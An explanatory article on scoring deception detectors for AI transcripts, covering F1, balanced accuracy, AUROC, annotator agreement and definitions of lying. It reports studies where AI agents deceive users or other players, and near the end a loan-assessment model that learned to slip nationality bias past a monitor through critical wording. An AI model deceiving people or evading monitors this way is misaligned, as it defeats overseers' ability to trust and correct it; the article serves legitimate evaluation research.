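# Why accuracy and F1 are not enough to evaluate a classifier when people disagree about the labels

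## Accuracy, F1 and annotator agreement explained

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. It might sort online comments into toxic and harmless, X-rays into healthy and diseased, or transcripts of AI systems into deceptive and honest. A detector is a classifier that looks for one behaviour, such as deception. To evaluate a detector, researchers ask people to label a set of items, then compare the detector's output with those labels. They usually publish the result as one number, most often accuracy or F1.

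People often label the same item differently, and an accuracy or F1 score does not show this. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag deceptive answers by other models, then compared its flags with people's labels. Twenty-two student volunteers labelled answers as deceptive, non-deceptive or unclear. The researchers took the majority label for each answer and dropped the unclear ones, which left 231 answers. The main text reports an F1 of 0.916 on deceptive answers, but does not report beside it how often the volunteers agreed with one another. Disagreement between annotators can matter a good deal. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a multi-agent game, three annotators each classified one agent's behaviour in the same 24 runs. The study's automatic classifier matched one annotator on 75% of the runs, another on 83% and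 the third on 96%. The classifier's output was the same in each comparison, so the differences came from the annotators' labels, though the sample is small and only five runs separate the lowest figure from the highest.

### Four counts and the scores built on them

Suppose that detector A reads 1,000 transcripts, that 100 of them are deceptive, and (for now) that nobody disputes which. The share of positive items, here 10%, is the base rate. Detector A's results fall into four groups:

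| | Detector A flags it | Detector A does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript is deceptive | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Transcript is honest | 40 false positives (FP) | 860 true negatives (TN) |

Most of the usual scores are calculated from these four counts. The last column below gives the scores of a useless detector that calls every transcript honest.

| Score | Formula | Detector A | "All honest" |
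|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.67 | undefined |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.73 | 0 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 4.4% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and TN / (TN + FP) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 of each class | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Accuracy is the share of transcripts that the detector gets right. Nine tenths of the test transcripts are honest, so a useless detector that labels every transcript honest reaches 0.90, only 0.04 below this detector's 0.94. Accuracy here mostly measures how the detector treats honest transcripts.

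Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive transcripts that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged all 1,000 transcripts would have a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18. The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so detector A's 860 correct decisions about honest transcripts add nothing to its F1.

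The false positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that the detector wrongly flags. It is easily confused with precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Detector A wrongly flags only 4.4% of honest transcripts, but a third of its flags are wrong because there are nine honest transcripts for every deceptive one.

Balanced accuracy deals with lopsided test sets by giving each class equal weight. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) credits it to Brodersen and colleagues (2010). In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) calls the same quantity macro recall and interprets it as the chance that the detector is right about an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. With two classes, any detector that guesses blindly will score about 0.50, whatever the base rate.

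F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If honesty were the positive class, detector A's F1 would be 0.97 instead of 0.73. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, but the name is also used for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. The two formulas give nearly the same result for detector A (0.847 and 0.849), but Opitz cites a proof that they can differ by as much as 0.5, so a macro-F1 reported without its formula is hard to interpret.

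The monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* shows how strongly F1 depends on the base rate. It agreed with the human label on 88.9% of the answers labelled deceptive and 88.6% of those labelled non-deceptive, yet its F1 was 0.916 on the deceptive class and 0.832 on the non-deceptive class. The F1 scores differ because more of the answers were labelled deceptive, roughly 68% as implied by the precision and recall that Asad and colleagues publish. If the monitor kept the same 88.9% and 88.6% rates on a test set like detector A's, where only 10% of items are deceptive, its precision on the deceptive class would fall from 0.94 to 0.46 and its F1 from 0.92 to 0.61.

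All of these metrics require a yes or no for each item. Many detectors produce a score instead, so someone has to choose a threshold above which an item counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more deceptive transcripts but wrongly flags more honest ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Detector A's test set contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 positive-negative pairs. An AUROC of 0.89 would mean that about 80,100 of them are in the right order, compared with about half for random scores.

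Calculating an AUROC still requires labels, which may be only indirectly based on human judgment. Asad and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.89 for detecting unprompted deception, using only the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true. The positive items are the answers that their monitor flagged, and the evidence for trusting the monitor is partly its agreement with the majority label of the student volunteers.

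### How several votes become one label

Detector A's counts were based on the assumption that each transcript had a correct label. In practice, the label usually comes from annotators' votes. If two annotators call a transcript deceptive and a third calls it honest, the majority label is "deceptive", and evaluators treat it as the truth. A transcript that all three call deceptive gets the same label. The first transcript is a contested item and the second a unanimous one, but a test set that stores only majority labels doesn't record the difference. To preserve it, a test set can store the label distribution, meaning the share of annotators who gave each label, which is 67% deceptive for the contested transcript and 100% for the unanimous one.

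When no label has a majority, researchers need another rule. The main labels in *Four Bridges* come from a panel of language models acting as judges. The judges were unanimous on 346 of the 392 baseline runs and split on 45. They produced no majority on the remaining run, so a human decided. Asad and colleagues instead excluded items labelled unclear. Both rules are reasonable, though excluding unclear items removes some of the answers that people found hardest to judge.

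### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to measure how far annotators agree is to count the items to which they gave the same label. This overstates things, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

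A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators read 100 transcripts, and each marks 10 as deceptive. They agree on 92, calling 6 deceptive and 86 honest. If each had assigned labels at random at the same rates, both would have said "deceptive" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of transcripts and "honest" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, which means the annotators achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The raw counts show the same weakness, since both annotators flagged only 6 of the 14 transcripts that at least one of them flagged as deceptive.

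Raw agreement becomes less informative as one label becomes more dominant. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators each use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. When the labels are evenly mixed, lower raw agreement can be the better result. Asad and colleagues had three other language models label 600 answers, half of which their monitor had flagged. The monitor agreed with one of these judges on 81.7% of answers, less than the 90% in the first example, but kappa was higher, at 0.63. With another judge, agreement was 69.5% and kappa was 0.39.

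Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators who label every item. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups by counting agreeing pairs (a two-to-one split contains one agreeing pair out of three). Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and can count some disagreements as worse than others.

Researchers often judge these coefficients by fixed cut-offs. By one common convention, values above 0.80 are reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The three human annotators in *Four Bridges* reached an alpha of 0.71 on the category of deception, which is in the tentative range. Specialists can agree more closely, as in *DECOR* (2026), where two experts on deception by language models labelled 600 scenarios with a kappa of 0.870 for the model's thoughts and 0.836 for its responses. But a coefficient is also an aggregate score, so it can hide lower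 agreement in part of the test set. On responses in *DECOR*'s education scenarios, kappa was only 0.554.

High agreement does not show that labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. They treat agreement as a precondition for valid labels because, they argue, if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are mistaken or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. Later writers have questioned whether inconsistency must have one of these two causes.

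### From noise to human label variation

For a long time researchers treated disagreement as noise around a single true answer. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) presented an influential early method for patient records in which observers make errors and the true answer is unavailable. The method starts with a provisional guess at the true answers and estimates each observer's error rates against that guess. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, giving reliable observers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. One careful observer can therefore outweigh two careless ones. The method assumes that every item has one true answer and that anyone who gives a different one has made an error.

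This seems right for a question such as whether a patient has had a certain operation, but much less obviously right for whether a comment is toxic or an answer misleads its reader. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) trace the alternative view, that disagreement is itself information, to work from 2014 and 2015. They add that most researchers who accepted this view when training models still tested those models against a single label. They attribute disagreement to three sources: people differ in outlook, items can be ambiguous, and the same person may answer differently on another day.

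Some researchers had instead proposed testing only on items with high agreement. This is appealing because a mistake on a unanimous item is very probably a real mistake. Basile and colleagues object that this might improve scores while hiding the real nature of the task. The objection looks strong for a deception detector, because nobody can remove the contested transcripts from those it will have to classify in use.

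*The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in how people label an item, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. She argues that majority labels still make sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird.

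How much disagreement is variation and how much is error depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, which record human judgements of which of several AI answers is better. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The proportions may be different when annotators judge whether an answer is deceptive. Xu and colleagues go further than most in holding that variation deserves preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). Evaluators who take no position on that can still want to know which disagreements are errors.

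Recent work tries to account for both annotator mistakes and legitimate disagreement. The statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) lets each annotator have their own true answer for each item, and adds separate terms for the item's difficulty, the annotator's consistent habits and momentary slips. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of training on data with conflicting labels and six ways of scoring that go beyond a single true label. Neither approach makes an isolated two-to-one vote easy to interpret. The third annotator may have been careless, in which case the majority label corrects a mistake, or may have had a good reason, in which case it discards a defensible answer, and kappa is the same either way.

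## How two detectors with the same F1 can fail differently

Suppose still that nobody disputes the labels in detector A's test set. A second detector, B, reads the same 1,000 transcripts.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts caught (TP) | 80 | 60 |
| Deceptive transcripts missed (FN) | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms (FP) | 40 | 5 |
| Honest transcripts cleared (TN) | 860 | 895 |
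| F1 | 160/220 = 8/11 | 120/165 = 8/11 |

Both detectors have an F1 of exactly 8/11, or about 0.73, so F1 can't help a company choose between them. But B misses twice as many deceptions as A and raises an eighth as many false alarms. A company that wants to catch nearly every deception would prefer A, while one with a single employee to read the flagged transcripts might well prefer B.

Coincidences like this are unavoidable with any single score, as Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) explain in *Selecting a classification performance measure*. A test set fixes the number of positive and negative items, so the four counts contain only two free quantities, for example recall and the false positive rate. A score that combines these into one number must give some different results the same value. On this test set, eleven different results have an F1 of 8/11. Of these, B's flags the fewest transcripts,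 and the one that flags the most catches all 100 deceptive transcripts and raises 75 false alarms.

### Moving to another base rate

The tie between A and B also depends on the base rate. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Out of N transcripts, bN are deceptive, and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are honest, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. In the ratio of correct flags to all flags, N cancels:

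precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For detector A this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.67, as before. Precision falls as b gets smaller. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that is right about 99% of fraudulent card transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions the detector flags are legitimate.

If each detector keeps its recall and false positive rate on a new set of 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% are deceptive, A catches 800 of the 1,000 deceptive transcripts and raises 4,400 false alarms. B catches 600 and raises 550.

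| Score | A at 10% | B at 10% | A at 1% | B at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 0.6% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Matthews correlation (explained below) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

When 1% of the transcripts are deceptive, B's F1 is more than twice A's. When half are deceptive, A scores higher, at 0.87 to B's 0.75. Their F1 scores are equal only at a base rate of 10%. Accuracy is no better a guide. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that labels every transcript honest catches no deception, yet its accuracy is 0.990, compared with 0.954 for A.

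An F1 measured at one base rate therefore does not apply at another, and base rates of deception vary widely. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI models use apps such as Gmail and Amazon for everyday tasks that put pressure on them to mislead the user. A judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 2.2% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's and none of Claude Opus 5's. A detector with detector A's recall and false positive rate would have an F1 of 0.83 on the Gemini runs and 0.42 on the DeepSeek runs.

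In many test sets, the researchers choose the base rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) pairs each trivia question with one prompt that encourages honesty and one that encourages lying, so about half of the answers are meant to be lies. This is a sensible way to get enough lies to study, but it gives a detector a higher F1 than it would get where lies are rare.

### Costs and true negatives

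F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, whatever a missed deception or a false alarm costs. On the original 1,000 transcripts, A makes 20 fewer misses than B and raises 35 more false alarms. A is therefore the better choice if a miss costs more than 1.75 times as much as a false alarm. On the 100,000 transcripts, A makes 200 fewer misses and raises 3,850 more false alarms, so a miss has to cost over 19 times as much. (This treats all misses as equally costly, which they may not be.)

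F1 belongs to a family of scores, the F-measures, that can weight precision and recall differently. Powers (2015) observes in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* that equal weights are so common that people often take "F-measure" to mean F1. For A and B, the choice of weights determines which detector scores higher. F2, which gives recall more weight, is 0.77 for A and 0.65 for B. F0.5, which gives precision more weight, is 0.69 for A and 0.83 for B. Neither version is more correct, so the evaluator has to decide which errors matter more.

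Because F1 ignores true negatives, it can also miss a large change in the false positive rate. If someone added 9,000 obviously honest transcripts to the test set and A cleared every one, A's false positive rate would fall from 4.4% to 0.4%, but its F1 would stay at 0.73. Powers considers F1 unsuitable for most purposes. Hand and colleagues take the milder view that ignoring true negatives suits some tasks, which seems right. A search engine's score, for example, should not rise because the engine correctly left out a huge number of irrelevant documents. F1 is less suitable for a deception monitor, because whoever runs the monitor will want to know how often it interrupts honest work.

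### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy avoids both problems. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing a judge that will estimate how often different AI models misbehave. If a model misbehaves at rate x, a judge with recall r and false positive rate f will flag misbehavior at a rate of rx + f(1 − x). When two models' true rates differ by some amount, their flagged rates differ by (r − f) times that amount. The multiplier r − f is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks real differences the least. J is 0.76 for detector A and 0.59 for B, so a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models would appear as 7.6 points with A and 5.9 with B.

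The choice of score can change which judge ranks higher. Collot and colleagues compared two real judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were safety violations. The first judge had a recall of 0.76 and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. The second had a recall of 0.57 and wrongly flagged 8%. The first had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75), but the second had a slightly higher F1 (0.47 versus 0.45).

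The argument from J is weaker when the behaviour is rare, because false alarms also add random noise. Suppose one model deceives in 1% of transcripts and another in 2%, and each detector classifies 10,000 transcripts from each model. A would measure a gap of about 0.76 percentage points with a standard error of 0.32, and B a gap of about 0.59 points with a standard error of 0.17. B shrinks the difference more but measures it more reliably, even though its balanced accuracy is lower.

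A classifier with high balanced accuracy can also have very low precision. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, describe a classifier that correctly labels 99% of positive items and 95% of negative ones, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.97. If one item in 1,000 is positive, only 2% of the items it flags are positive, though it can still be useful for ruling cases out.

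They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between the labels and the detector's yes-or-no outputs. Chicco and Jurman (2020) had already argued for it over F1 and accuracy in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. MCC is high only if the detector does well on both classes and if both its positive and its negative outputs are mostly right. For the classifier with 2% precision, it is only 0.14. But MCC depends on the base rate, and Chicco and colleagues warn against comparing it across data sets. In their example, a classifier that labels about 70% of each class correctly has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced test set, while a better one that labels about 80% of each class correctly has an MCC of 0.3 where 5% of items are positive. MCC is also almost as uninformative as F1 for distinguishing A from B, which tie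 on F1 and have MCCs of 0.70 and 0.72 on the original test set.

Near-ties of this kind also occur in real tests of lie detection. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) covers Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics. On answers from one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, a prompted classifier had a balanced accuracy of 83.2%, and a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) had 82.7%. The prompted classifier flagged 95.5% of the untruthful answers and 29.0% of the truthful ones, while the probe flagged 68.7% of the untruthful answers and 3.2% of the truthful ones.

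### Ranking quality and threshold quality

A and B could even be the same detector with two different thresholds. Lowering B's threshold until it caught 20 more deceptive transcripts might also add 35 false alarms, which would turn it into A. We can't tell from their four counts, because those depend both on how well the detector ranks deceptive transcripts above honest ones and on how well someone chose the threshold. Separating the two matters because a bad threshold is easy to change, while fixing a bad ranking requires a better detector.

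AUROC measures only the ranking and does not depend on the base rate, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect faulty tool calls, treats it as reliable for comparing models that make errors at different rates. But a detector in use needs a threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that the chosen threshold will work. Suppose that in development all deceptive transcripts score between 0.7 and 0.9 and all honest ones below 0.4, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.5. If every score is half as large on new transcripts, the ranking is still perfect and AUROC is still 1.0, but the detector catches nothing. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model's scores often shift when the data come from a new source, and recommends also reporting how far recall and the false positive rate drift at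 a fixed threshold.

Deception probes show how far apart the two qualities can be. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several probes on multiple-choice answers that a model had given wrongly, against its own established belief, in a harmful context. At the earlier of the two layers they examined, with the default threshold of 0.5, three of the probes did as follows:

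| Probe | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Truth2D | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Mass-mean | 0.62 | 0.00 |

With an AUROC of 0.64, the probe can reach a recall of 0.96 only by also flagging at least about a third of the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues chose AUROC as their main score because they were studying what information the activations contain, and it is reasonable for that purpose. They leave strict limits on false positives to future work.

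AUROC gives every part of the ranking equal weight. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that swapping any two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount. In detector A's test set, each such swap adds 1/90,000, whether it is among the highest scores, where it could remove a false alarm, or among the lowest, where nobody would set a threshold.

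Many researchers switch to the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, when positive items are rare. McDermott and colleagues argue that rarity does not justify the switch. AUPRC gives more credit for corrections among the highest scores than among lower ones. This suits a team that can only review the top few flags, but it can also favour improvements for groups with higher base rates. AUPRC also brings back the problem of comparing results across test sets, since a detector that scores at random has an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

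### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Another approach is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, set the threshold accordingly and report recall there. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that recall at a false positive rate of 1% can matter more than AUROC when monitoring is costly. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims in the agents' reports, and its AUROC was 0.979. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 7 of the 37 runs that contained such claims (18.9%). It caught 21 (56.8%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The percentages are rough because there were so few runs, but a reader who saw only the AUROC would hardly expect the probe to miss 30 of the 37 at the strictest setting.

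Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a detector can reach any recall by flagging more items. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which studies AI systems that check code for defects, reports its auditor's recall of 30.0% only alongside its false positive rate of 16.0%.

In *AgentDecept*, the false positive rate is per turn of the conversation and recall is per run, so the two figures do not give the chance that a whole honest run triggers an alarm. Recall depends on how the threshold is set. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%.

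Precision depends on recall and the base rate as well as the false positive rate. With a false positive rate and a base rate of 1%, the formula gives a precision of 0.49 for a recall of 96% and 0.43 for a recall of 73.2%, so more than half of the flags would be wrong in either case. The real false positive rate will also be above 1% if the honest text used to set the threshold is easier to classify than the honest text in use.

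### The case for one number

People still need single scores to make decisions, despite how much these scores omit. A team may have fifty versions of a detector and be able to deploy only one. If one version has the best recall and another the best precision, a table of results doesn't show which to deploy. Hand and colleagues add that comparing classifiers on several measures can fail to produce any order at all, since classifier 1 may beat classifier 2, which beats classifier 3, which beats classifier 1. A single score always gives a ranking, and on an unchanged test set it also lets a team see whether its detector is improving.

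A score for the whole test set is also less noisy than scores for small slices of it. With 100 deceptive transcripts and a true recall of 0.80, the standard error of measured recall is 4 percentage points. For a slice with 10 deceptive transcripts, it is about 13 points. Someone who compares two detectors on twenty such slices will find large differences even if the detectors are equally good.

Developers can also choose the measures that flatter their detector. A's developer could advertise recall and balanced accuracy, B's could advertise precision and MCC, and all of their figures would be true. When Chicco and colleagues ranked four classifiers on a colon cancer data set, a different classifier came first on each of three measures. Developers can't choose a flattering measure this way if they have to commit to one score before seeing the results. Publishing only one score doesn't limit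 that freedom if they choose it afterwards.

There is some evidence that matching the score to the task leads to better decisions. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases of choosing one of three judges to rank five AI models by how often they misbehaved. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge in 75.2% of cases, compared with 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges' recalls and false positive rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so many were far worse than any a real team would consider, and choosing among good judges may be harder. When nobody yet knows how a detector will be used or how much harm its errors will do, McDermott and colleagues see no reason to value correcting one error over another, which makes AUROC a defensible choice.

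These are good reasons to choose one score in advance and pick the winner by it, but not to publish only that score. The four counts fit on one line, and readers can use them to calculate precision and F1 at their own base rate and to weight misses and false alarms as they see fit. Without the counts, a choice that was right for the test set can easily be wrong elsewhere. For example, a team that compared A and B by F1 on a half-deceptive test set would choose A. On the 100,000 transcripts, A would catch 200 more deceptions than B but give reviewers 3,850 more false alarms to read.

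## Why people disagree about whether a transcript is deceptive

The comparison of detectors A and B assumed that 100 of the 1,000 transcripts were deceptive. An evaluator can't assume this and must first get labels. Suppose a customer-service model falsely tells a customer that the shop never refunds opened packages. Two annotators label the transcript deceptive and a third labels it honest. The third annotator may have misread the shop's policy, or may have a narrower idea of deception. The guidelines may not cover false statements made under pressure from an employer. Or the transcript may not show whether the model knew the real policy, in which case all three annotators were guessing.

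| Reason for the split | Would more annotators help? | Would clearer instructions help? |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Yes, if the others don't make the same one | A little |
| Vague guidelines | No, more people would guess at the rule | Yes |
| Different standards | They would show how common each standard is | Only by imposing one standard on everyone |
| A fact missing from the transcript | No | No, though annotators could mark the item "can't tell" |

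### Which disagreements an evaluator can fix

Slips are the easiest cause of disagreement to deal with, because a majority vote corrects most of them. If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of transcripts, the majority of three annotators is wrong on 2.8% of them and the majority of five on 0.9%. Adding annotators doesn't help if they all misread the same confusing line.

*Four Bridges* shows how the wording of labeling rules can cause disagreement. In this game, four agents choose among four rooms, one of which is a "death room" where players lose points. Only one agent knows which room it is, and the annotators had to decide whether that agent was honest. They disagreed mostly about whether a plan to send another player to the death room came from the informed agent, and whether proposing such a plan still counts as deceptive if the agent later gives a warning. The written rules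 do answer the second question (the run counts as "mixed"), so worked examples would probably help more than extra annotators. Merging the detailed categories into honest, mixed and deceptive raised alpha from 0.71 to 0.76, but with 24 runs a difference that small could be chance.

Differences in standards are harder to remove. The two experts in *DECOR* used a fairly precise scheme that divided deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation (vague framing that hides a problem). They agreed on at least 94% of responses in each of four domains, including healthcare and the economy, but on only 78.3% in education. *DECOR* says this is because strategic equivocation is hard to distinguish from the simplification that teaching requires. A teacher who says that electrons circle the nucleus like planets is simplifying, and reasonable people may differ about when a simplification becomes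 misleading. An evaluator could write a rule to settle such cases, but the rule would enforce one of the views.

The experts in *DECOR* discussed each disagreement until they settled on one label. Like a majority label, the agreed label doesn't show that anyone disagreed. The agreement rates imply that education accounted for 26 of the 49 disagreements about responses, but nobody could tell this from the final labels. An evaluator who has annotators discuss their disagreements should also keep the original labels.

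Missing facts are a different problem, because annotators can't recover them by reading the transcript more carefully. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compares two specially trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only that one is lying. Without the models' written reasoning, the two transcripts have the same structure, so an annotator could only guess which one contains the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish such cases from "contextual falsehoods", which contradict something earlier in the transcript. For example, annotators can see the contradiction if a tool reports that a payment failed and the model then says it went through.

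Evaluators can sometimes collect the missing fact separately. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for cases like the opened package. Before each conversation, the model reads the company's policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund. No customer is present, and the model has no incentive to deny the claim. The researchers score the later conversation for deception only if the model answered correctly. This rules out one innocent explanation for a false denial, that the model didn't know the customer was entitled to a refund. The check covers only the fact the question asked about, so if the model invents a fee or a deadline, the researchers still can't tell what it knew about those.

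When nobody can collect the fact that would settle a case, the evaluator needs a rule for labeling it. Asad and colleagues let their volunteers answer "unclear", but instructed their monitor to treat an answer as non-deceptive when the evidence was insufficient. That rule is sensible for avoiding unfounded accusations, but if it were used to label a test set, the honest class would include transcripts that nobody could judge. A detector that correctly flagged some of them as deceptive would be marked wrong.

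### What counts as lying or deceiving

Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to label. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, a prisoner in a story by Jean-Paul Sartre lies even though what he says is true. He tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

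Liars' Bench, a test set of lies by language models, uses a simpler definition, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). A model lies if it states something it believes to be false, whether or not it intends anyone to believe the statement. Some philosophers also say that lying doesn't require this intention. One of their examples is a witness who testifies falsely because he fears the defendant, without expecting or wanting anybody in court to believe him. They say he is lying, and many people would agree.

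Neither definition covers statements that are true but misleading. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. Mary truthfully answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before. Definitions of deception, as opposed to lying, usually include cases like this. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts any deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Four Bridges* goes further and counts an agent as deceptive if it neither shares information the others need nor uses it to help them.

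Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a transcript whose label depends on the definition of deception. In the prompt, taken from an early version of Liars' Bench, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and demands a single letter in reply. The user says that the correct answer would help to build a bioweapon and that a wrong one would make the project fail. The model, Gemma 3 27B, gives a wrong letter, then adds that its response is "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal".

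If Gemma knows the right answer, it has stated something it believes to be false, so an annotator using the Liars' Bench definition should label the transcript a lie. An annotator using the traditional definition has to decide whether Gemma intended the user to believe the wrong answer. Smith and colleagues think this unlikely, because a model trying to fool the user probably wouldn't announce it. If they're right, the transcript isn't a lie under this definition. The two annotators could therefore give opposite labels even if both read the transcript carefully and followed their instructions. The traditional definition doesn't fully settle the case, because Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma might have been trying to deceive the user but unable to suppress its usual disclaimer.

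The choice of definition can also change the base rate, which affects precision and F1. *Four Bridges* classifies 285 of its 392 baseline runs (73%) as deceptive. Only four of these are in categories that require the agent to say something insincere. In one, the agent made a false statement about the rooms or its own knowledge, and in three it falsely offered to take the death room. In the rest, the agent either suggested the death room to another player or let someone walk into it. In one such run, after another player had chosen the death room, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote only "Confirmed, I'll take [West]. Good luck everyone!", which contained no false statement. Each run gets only one category, so more than four may contain false statements, but a detector built to find lies could still miss most of what *Four Bridges* calls deception.

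### Beliefs and aims that a transcript doesn't show

Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, by which they mean systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. A dangerous AI system might use this kind of deception to get through a safety test. To evaluate a detector for it, researchers need transcripts that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or not. Smith and colleagues argue that there aren't yet enough of these transcripts, and they describe three problems with producing them.

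Misleading behaviour may be a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play has misled its owner about needing the toilet. It may have planned this, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. The owner could test this by acting openly sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* applies similar reasoning to a language model trained always to say that the sky is green. The model isn't strategically deceptive, because its answer doesn't depend on what it believes about the world or about the listener.

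Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy used the summary to make the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision. It might have been hiding its reasons from the monitor on purpose, or have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could determine which it was.

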